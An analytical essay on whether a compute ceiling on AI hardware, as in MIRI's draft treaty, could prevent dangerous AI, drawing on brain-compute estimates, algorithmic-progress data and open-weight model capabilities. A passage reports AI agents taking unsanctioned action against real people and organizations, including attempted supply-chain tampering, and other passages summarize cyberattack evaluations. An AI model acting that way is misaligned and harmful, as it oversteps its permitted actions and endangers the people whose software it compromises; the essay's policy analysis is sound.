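Pimpale and colleagues related compute to scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, rather than to imitation. They tried six ways of forecasting scores and checked each against the later results of 38 models. For frontier models, the best forecasts based on release date missed by about 8 percentage points on average, while the best based on training compute missed by more than 10. Compute was the better measure of ability when they compared the two directly across all the models, large and small. Their explanation for the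 success of release dates is that a date reflects both larger training runs and better methods, while training compute reflects only the first. This is a problem for a ceiling, because training with 10^24 FLOP produces a different level of ability each year.

Benchmarks are closer to real work than loss is. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would complete 66 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of computer security problems. But no one has shown how much damage an AI with that score could do, so a regulator using this method would still have to guess what score indicates a dangerous capability.

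### The human brain as an example

General intelligence is possible with as much computing power as the human brain has. Carlsmith, working for Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much that is. The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying a signal perhaps once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allowed up to 100 operations to represent the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method scales up computer models of the retina to the whole brain. Its estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the model.

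Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. On his central estimate, a single H100 is therefore fast enough to match a person, given the right software, and MIRI's ceiling would allow anyone to own sixteen. He stressed that the software might be very hard to create, and that computers need more than speed, such as memory.

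These figures are for running a mind, but a training limit applies to the compute used to produce one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's work to estimate that compute in six ways. The simplest treats growing up as training. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's proposed prohibition on training runs starts at the same figure, although MIRI does not give this estimate as a reason.

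Cotra thought this figure much too low for AI and raised it about a thousandfold. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained for 10,000 lifetimes, but neither came close to transforming the economy. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. If a human lifetime's worth of computation were nearly enough, some company could probably have trained a transformative model already for $30 million to $1 billion.

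The other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI summarizes all six, after Cotra's adjustments, with the weight she gave to each:

| Starting point | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
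| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates are too low. "Feedback" means how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This is almost immediate when the model is predicting the next word, but might take years for each change when it is learning to run a company. Cotra called this her largest source of uncertainty. The evolutionary estimate is even cruder, assuming that the average ancestor had the brain of a small worm and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

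The first and last rows differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range for choosing a legal limit. The estimates are also based on the algorithms of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the forecast, says Cotra predicted the growth of AI spending rather well but assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the true rate was nearer 200 percent. That error is a major reason her expected date for transformative AI, around 2050, looks about twenty years too late.

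Every row in the table is still above 10^24, most by a factor of more than a hundred million. These figures would make MIRI's limit look extremely cautious if they were minimums, but Carlsmith's point about the bridge applies to them too. The brain shows roughly how much compute is sufficient, and nobody knows whether evolution found an efficient way to build a mind or merely the first one that worked.

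### Why MIRI chose 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI writes that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need to train an ASI" (an artificial superintelligence), an automated AI researcher, or any other notable dangerous capability. It considered using scaling laws to estimate this but rejected them because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt succeeded in freezing algorithms and data.

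MIRI argues that ignorance about *M* is a reason to set the limit well below where *M* might be, just as a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. The goal is still to let people have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and MIRI grants that too low a limit would sacrifice a huge amount of value.

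The 10^24 threshold is safe only if nobody can train a superintelligence with that much computation using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would watch each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 to check that it used only approved older methods. Nobody would watch runs below 10^22, so a secret group could use a newly discovered algorithm. The 10^22 threshold is therefore safe only if that much computation would be too little to train a superintelligence even with advances from illegal research.

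Practical matters also influenced the choice. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025, and hobbyists would not reach 10^22 FLOP by accident. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better algorithms would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. MIRI gave little weight to ease of monitoring, which would favor a higher limit.

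MIRI also considered what the limit should prevent. Someone worried about unemployment might want to prevent any model better than existing ones. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes would require considerably more compute than the best models of 2025. Because it doesn't know how much more, it still recommends a limit below the existing frontier.

The fog comparison is a good argument against driving on as before. It is less useful for choosing a number because, like Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a low chip limit, it has no natural stopping point. It also assumes the driver already knows the cliff is there. The figure of 10^24 seems to come mainly from the models of 2025. People had been using models a little above that size without catastrophe, so slightly smaller ones made with the same methods were probably safe too. This is a sensible way to choose a provisional limit,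 but it depends heavily on the judgment that the existing models were harmless.

### Were the models of 2025 and 2026 harmless?

MIRI wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense," by which it meant superintelligence and comparable threats. It was less confident about other dangers, because AI companies had begun saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside those companies.

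In 2026, AI models improved at cyberattacks faster than AISI had estimated. AISI estimates how long a task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Both completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, so the test could not measure the limit of their ability.

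AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones," is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower," succeeding in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI says the results do not show how the models would perform against real systems with active defenses.

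Later in the year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, which AISI discovered during a routine test. AISI traced the episode to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had tried to tamper with software that other people would install (a supply-chain attack). In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The 2025 judgment still holds for superintelligence, since none of these findings amounts to an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it is no longer safe to assume that existing models are harmless for large-scale cyberattacks. They are close enough to dangerous that whether they qualify depends on where a regulator sets the threshold. When MIRI wrote, it was already uncertain whether existing models could give dangerous help with biological weapons.

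This affects the treaty's design as well as the number. Scher and colleagues concentrate on preventing training, but they say governments must also control the use of any existing model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Their agreement would let people keep using models made before it took effect, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

A regulator still can't use the tests to find the least training compute that would produce a model capable of a cyberattack, because AISI reports what a model can do and not how many operations went into training it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may provide some of the missing information. Their parameters are public, so outsiders can estimate the training compute if they also know roughly how much data the developer used. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability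 of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator relying on open models would learn an upper bound on the minimum compute only after thousands of people had a copy of the model.

### What if the minimum is 10^20?

When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought it might be possible to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the level at which monitoring would begin and a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's prohibition would begin. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about 27 hours, and sixteen of them, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do so in less than two hours. A good gaming computer might need a week.

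The commenter offered no evidence for the figure of 10^20 FLOP, which is very low. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does that much computation in a little over a day. A training method that produced a superintelligence with so little compute would have to be thousands of times more efficient than human childhood. Still, no experiment could rule it out, for the reason given at the start. An AI also wouldn't be limited, as a brain is, to learning from one slow life with a design that evolution could never start afresh.

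The commenter concludes that enforcing such a limit would be very impractical, so people should choose a plan that does not require it. This conclusion does not depend on 10^20 being right. If *M* is that low, the condition *O* < *C* < *M* from the beginning of the discussion fails, because millions of households already own enough hardware. A ceiling relies on *M* being high, so lowering it from sixteen chips to eight would not help in this case. Only limits on research, or defenses that work against a superintelligence, could help.

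It would be strange to leave data centers with 100,000 chips unregulated because a gaming computer might conceivably be enough to produce a dangerous capability. But that possibility does count against treating any hardware limit as a guarantee, and it gives some support to MIRI's decision to restrict research on algorithms too.

### Whether compute tracks danger at all

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds based on computation are shortsighted and likely to fail. Smaller models often beat larger ones. Falcon 180B (2023), with 180 billion parameters, did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B (2024), with 8 billion. Better data, further training and more computation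 when the model is used can all improve a model without a larger initial training run.

In the main reply, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, including tests of what it can do, and the results would determine which precautions its developer had to take. This is now the usual view among people who design such rules. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common initial metric for deciding which models need further evaluation and oversight.

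Heim and Koessler seem to have the stronger argument on training thresholds like the EU's. A filter can be crude if a second test follows it, and examining a few harmless large models takes little effort. Their argument is much weaker for an unlicensed ceiling on hardware, because a small model that turns out to be dangerous never reaches the second test. Hooker's examples illustrate this problem, since they involve later, smaller models outperforming earlier, larger ones.

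MIRI answers that computation would track ability better under its agreement than it does now, because the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms and, to some extent, improvements in data. This is probably right. Much of the difference between Falcon and Llama came from a year of progress in methods and data, and if that progress stopped, computation would explain more of the remaining difference in ability. But a country that adopted the ceiling without the research restrictions could not answer Hooker's objection this way.

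## How better algorithms lower that minimum

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If reaching a given capability takes 10^25 FLOP this year and 2.5 × 10^24 next year, the methods have become four times as efficient.

Researchers usually summarize this as a yearly efficiency factor, *g*. If *g* stays the same, the minimum dangerous compute after *t* years is

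*M*(*t*) = *M*(0) / *g*^*t*

where *M*(0) is the minimum now. Two common estimates of *g* are about 3 and about 6. For a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, they give:

| Years from now | FLOP needed if *g* = 3 | FLOP needed if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the slower rate leaves a requirement eight times as high as the faster rate does. The requirement falls to 10^22 FLOP, the level where monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over six years at the slower rate and in less than four at the faster rate.

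A fixed legal limit therefore allows more capable models every year. MIRI's agreement might take two years to come into force. By then, 10^24 FLOP would produce as much ability as 9 × 10^24 did at the start if *g* is 3, or 3.6 × 10^25 if *g* is 6. Both are well above the roughly 4 × 10^24 that DeepSeek-R1 used, so a limit that MIRI set just below the good models of 2025 would already allow better ones when it took effect.

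Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act has no automatic formula for adjusting its 10^25 threshold.

### Lower prices and fewer operations

The price of reaching a given level of ability falls faster than the number of operations required, because chips improve too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much training speed each year. With *g* at 3, the price would then fall 3.9-fold a year. A regulator who mistook 3.9 for *g* would be wrong about *M* by a factor of almost four after five years. Cheaper chips affect an unlicensed ceiling only by raising *O*, the amount that ordinary people own.

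Prices can also fall because competition leads sellers to cut their profit margins, without any change in their methods. *Price of Progress* dealt with this by using only open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares that result with two others. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the factor was about 4.

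### How researchers measure the yearly factor

The figure of about 3 comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Its dataset contains 103 transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and 127 models of other kinds, mostly older. The researchers compared how much computation models from different years needed to predict text equally well, and concluded that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

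This is a historical average, mostly over models far smaller than those of 2026. Newer models also tended to be larger, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from better methods rather than size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this might shrink the total about tenfold, which would bring *g* down to roughly 2.

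The estimate of about 6 is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to measure ability on real tests, but any one test works only for a few years. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. So they put models and tests on a single scale:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

In this formula, *C* is the model's capability (not the ceiling), *D* is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The formula lets researchers compare a model that took only hard tests with one that took only easy ones, as long as scores from other models link the two sets of tests.

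Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

One likely reason for the higher figure is that test scores reflect post-training, which a study of text prediction mostly misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were nearly equal after pretraining, the initial training on text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developer's software rewards success. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, or about sixteen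 months of frontier progress.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it set a new state of the art, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, which still used a small share of total training compute and gave large returns.

But test scores can also exaggerate progress. A developer who trains a model on the kinds of problems in popular tests raises the measured *g*, even if the model gets no better at anything a regulator worries about. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialization. Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their general ability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. None of these estimates is for a dangerous capability, so the compute needed to give useful help with a pathogen could be falling faster or slower than the average.

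### What the companies' own data add

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released data that AI companies rarely share, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss was measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

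These numbers look small because loss is a logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate," takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over many predictions. A fall of 0.022 in this average means that the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 2 percent, and a fall of 0.156 means that it rose by about 17 percent.

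As Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and leaves out training compute. A company can lower its loss by training a bigger model with old methods, so the chart doesn't show that *g* is now seven times higher.

The timing may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into one model in about March 2026, and used larger training runs soon afterwards. This fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on the chart despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. Two general indexes of capability show no matching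 break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about a later METR note.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's loss data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This is a concern for anyone who relies on outside estimates of *g*, because a researcher who overestimates the compute behind a good recent model will give its methods too little credit and probably underestimate how fast *M* is falling.

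Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. This would help a regulator because loss reflects both compute and pretraining methods, so nobody would have to estimate *g* for pretraining. But measuring a model's loss requires a cooperative developer, and a ceiling is meant for hardware whose owner the authorities may not know. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised two further problems. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining would not cover, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

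### Jumps

Progress arrives unevenly, which an average yearly factor doesn't show. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, at about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at *g* = 3. A regulator who had allowed for one year of progress at that rate would have had a threefold margin, and the gain from the transformer alone would have been more than twice that.

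Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were another jump. Epoch AI found an acceleration around their arrival in 2024 on three of the four measures it checked. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of machine learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. A single advance can therefore reduce the computing power needed for one capability while barely changing it for another, which is another reason to estimate *M* separately for each danger.

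The ceiling's safety margin should be at least as large as the biggest jump in algorithmic efficiency that could happen before the next review. Nobody knows how big that jump could be. One past jump was estimated at sevenfold, but that estimate relied on years of data and came long after the paper appeared.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They took a small modern transformer, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Together, these changes accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, whose effects they estimated from published work, contributed less than another factor of ten. So at small scale they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, or a *g* of at most about 1.5 over eleven years.

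The researchers think most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, and the 2022 discovery by Hoffmann and colleagues of a better balance between model size and data. This was a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023.

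Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found somewhat faster progress at small scale once they included data. They combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they raised efficiency about 44-fold in six years, a *g* of 1.9. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

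If this is right, the simple formula overstates how soon small machines could run dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today. The first few improvements might cut that requirement quickly, because they apply to large runs. But inventions that help only large runs help less as the requirement falls, so *M* should fall more slowly as it approaches what a small group of chips could do. Gundlach and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that past progress has favored developers with a lot of compute over small ones.

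This is good news for a hardware ceiling, but I would not want a regulator to lean on it heavily.

Both experiments leave out post-training and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). Either could help small machines a great deal.

### Would a ceiling slow progress by itself?

Researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a limit on hardware might also keep *M* from falling. Barnett tested this idea on 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

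Many of the innovations took little computing to develop. The experiments for the original transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a training run over many chips, required a system about as fast as fifty H100s.

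Barnett then asked which innovations would have fit under various caps. Limiting hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A ceiling of sixteen H100s would have ruled out no more than the cap of eight. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett works for the organization that proposed the ceiling, and his result is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for that organization.

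The estimates could be too low, because published papers leave out failed experiments and later researchers often spent far more compute confirming that an idea worked at scale. Barnett also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where experiments may be much larger. The estimates could also be too high, because researchers under a cap would use their hardware more carefully or run it for longer. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is hard to reconcile with half of the cataloged inventions fitting on eight chips, unless most of that compute goes into failures and large-scale tests.

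The computing operations used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware needed grew about 2.1-fold. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

Barnett's result is about making discoveries, while Gundlach and colleagues studied how much the discoveries help. Together, they suggest that a strict cap on all training would let researchers keep inventing things but take away much of the benefit, since some of the best inventions help only in large runs. An unlicensed ceiling with no such cap would limit neither the inventions nor their benefit. Licensed companies would keep experimenting in their large data centers, and whatever they published or leaked would lower *M* for everyone below the ceiling.

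### Restricting the research

MIRI would respond by restricting the research as well as the hardware. Under its draft, governments would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. As an example of the second kind, Barnett warns that better methods for training across scattered sites could seriously weaken controls on compute. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and similar means.

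The list of approved techniques makes it fairly simple to inspect the monitored training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list, not judge whether an unfamiliar one is dangerous. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are not checked against the list.

The gap between MIRI's two thresholds determines how well the research ban has to work. Suppose 10^24 FLOP is safe with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP then stay safe until secret research has improved efficiency 100-fold. That takes a little over four years if efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3), and about two and a half years at *g* = 6. For the margin to last through a twenty-year halt, *g* would have to stay below about 1.26, so the ban would have to stop most progress.

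That would be hard to do with interviews and whistleblowers, since a researcher with a new idea may need only a few chips and a notebook. In May 2025, six months before the draft treaty, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed as an open question what ways there are to control AI development other than compute and security.

It is also hard to say which research to ban. The same work that reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model does so for a medical or translation model too, and much of the progress that Patel and Han measured came from better filtering of web pages. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempted a definition for a milder policy, which would limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather include harmless work by mistake than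 miss something important, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities is reasonable if the aim is to slow down a large company, but it would be a poor rule for protecting a ceiling, because by Barnett's figures developing the transformer would have counted as negligible.

A government with the power to decide which mathematics people may study could also abuse that power, and inspections could expose trade or military secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, might leak sensitive information and would give up some benefits of AI. They reply that the present course carries more authoritarian risk, that the banned research is narrow, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction far exceeds the risks society accepts elsewhere. They agree that bans are usually a bad way to handle dangerous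 technology but consider superintelligence an exception.

Someone who accepts their estimate of the danger should probably accept the loss of research. The reply is much weaker as an answer to the enforcement problem, since a justified ban can still fail. It is also of little use to a government that wants a ceiling only to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, because such a broad ban on research would be much harder to defend for those purposes.

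### When AI does the research

The formula assumes that *g* is constant, but AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so *g* could rise. If *g* began at 3 and doubled every year, *M* would fall 216-fold in three years, the same as at a constant 6. In the fourth year it would fall another 24-fold.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes when such a runaway could happen without new hardware. Whether it does depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also mean more research effort from the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress fizzles out.

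If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a runaway is less likely, because companies measured their past progress while their training runs were growing, which would overstate the gains at a fixed scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried the new methods at 10^25, they might have matched only what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, when their training runs have not grown much. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

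There is good evidence that AI speeds up the people who build it. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to a METR analysis summarized in the organization's *Notes*, this increase implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

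It is less clear that this has raised *g* yet. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The two companies may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, in which case Anthropic's recent speedup came from catching up with a known method.

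A ceiling of sixteen H100s would do little about automated research, most of which would happen in large licensed data centers. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors there would have to check that nobody was using existing models to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have already begun to automate more of their own development.

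## Dangerous uses that need no large training run

Better algorithms lower the minimum dangerous compute, *M*, over years, but publishing a model's weights (its parameters) can lower it in a day. *M* depends on the best methods available at the time, and once a dangerous model is on the internet, people can download it instead of training their own.

Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need more than eleven years to repeat that training, but anyone can download the finished model instead. If a developer released the weights of a model that could design a pathogen, people could likewise get it without training it themselves.

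A ceiling based on the computing power needed to train a model from scratch blocks only one route to a dangerous capability. Someone with a few chips can instead take a published model and run it as is, train it further, use its outputs to train a smaller one, or run it for longer on each problem.

### Running a downloaded model

Running a model takes few operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^18 operations to write 100 million tokens, the most AISI allows for a whole simulated network attack. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI would prohibit a training run.

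Memory is the harder requirement, because a chip needs the parameters close at hand for every token. Epoch AI adds up three parts:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500 in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far, and 2 for overhead. The remaining 23 gigabytes or so can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters if the user compresses each weight to roughly 4 bits, which takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter.

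Many open models are much larger than that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so by the same formula some well-known open models need roughly this much hardware:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 31 billion | 17 GB | one RTX 5090 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 65 GB | one H100 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 407 GB | six H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 GB | about twenty H100s |

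GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is far too big for a household computer but fits easily under MIRI's ceiling of sixteen H100s. About fifteen gaming cards, costing less than $40,000 in total at 2025 prices, could also hold it, though slow links between the cards would limit its speed.

Kimi K3 is too big for the memory of sixteen H100s, but the ceiling limits arithmetic speed, not memory. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve of them could hold the model. The H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, yet the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that it runs models 20 percent faster than the H100. An owner could have more than a hundred H20s and still be below sixteen H100-equivalents.

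### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days downloadable models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

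Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on its index of cyber ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months combines two kinds of test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind on "The Last Ones," the 32-step simulated attack. In that attack, it kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, which was four months older.

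A model six months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its delivery to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

These past lags are a poor basis for a timetable. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish, and it would grow every month if they stopped publishing.

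### What fits on one household machine

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open models that fit on one top gaming card. The open models trailed by 6 to 7.5 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a composite index. They trailed by just over 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences.

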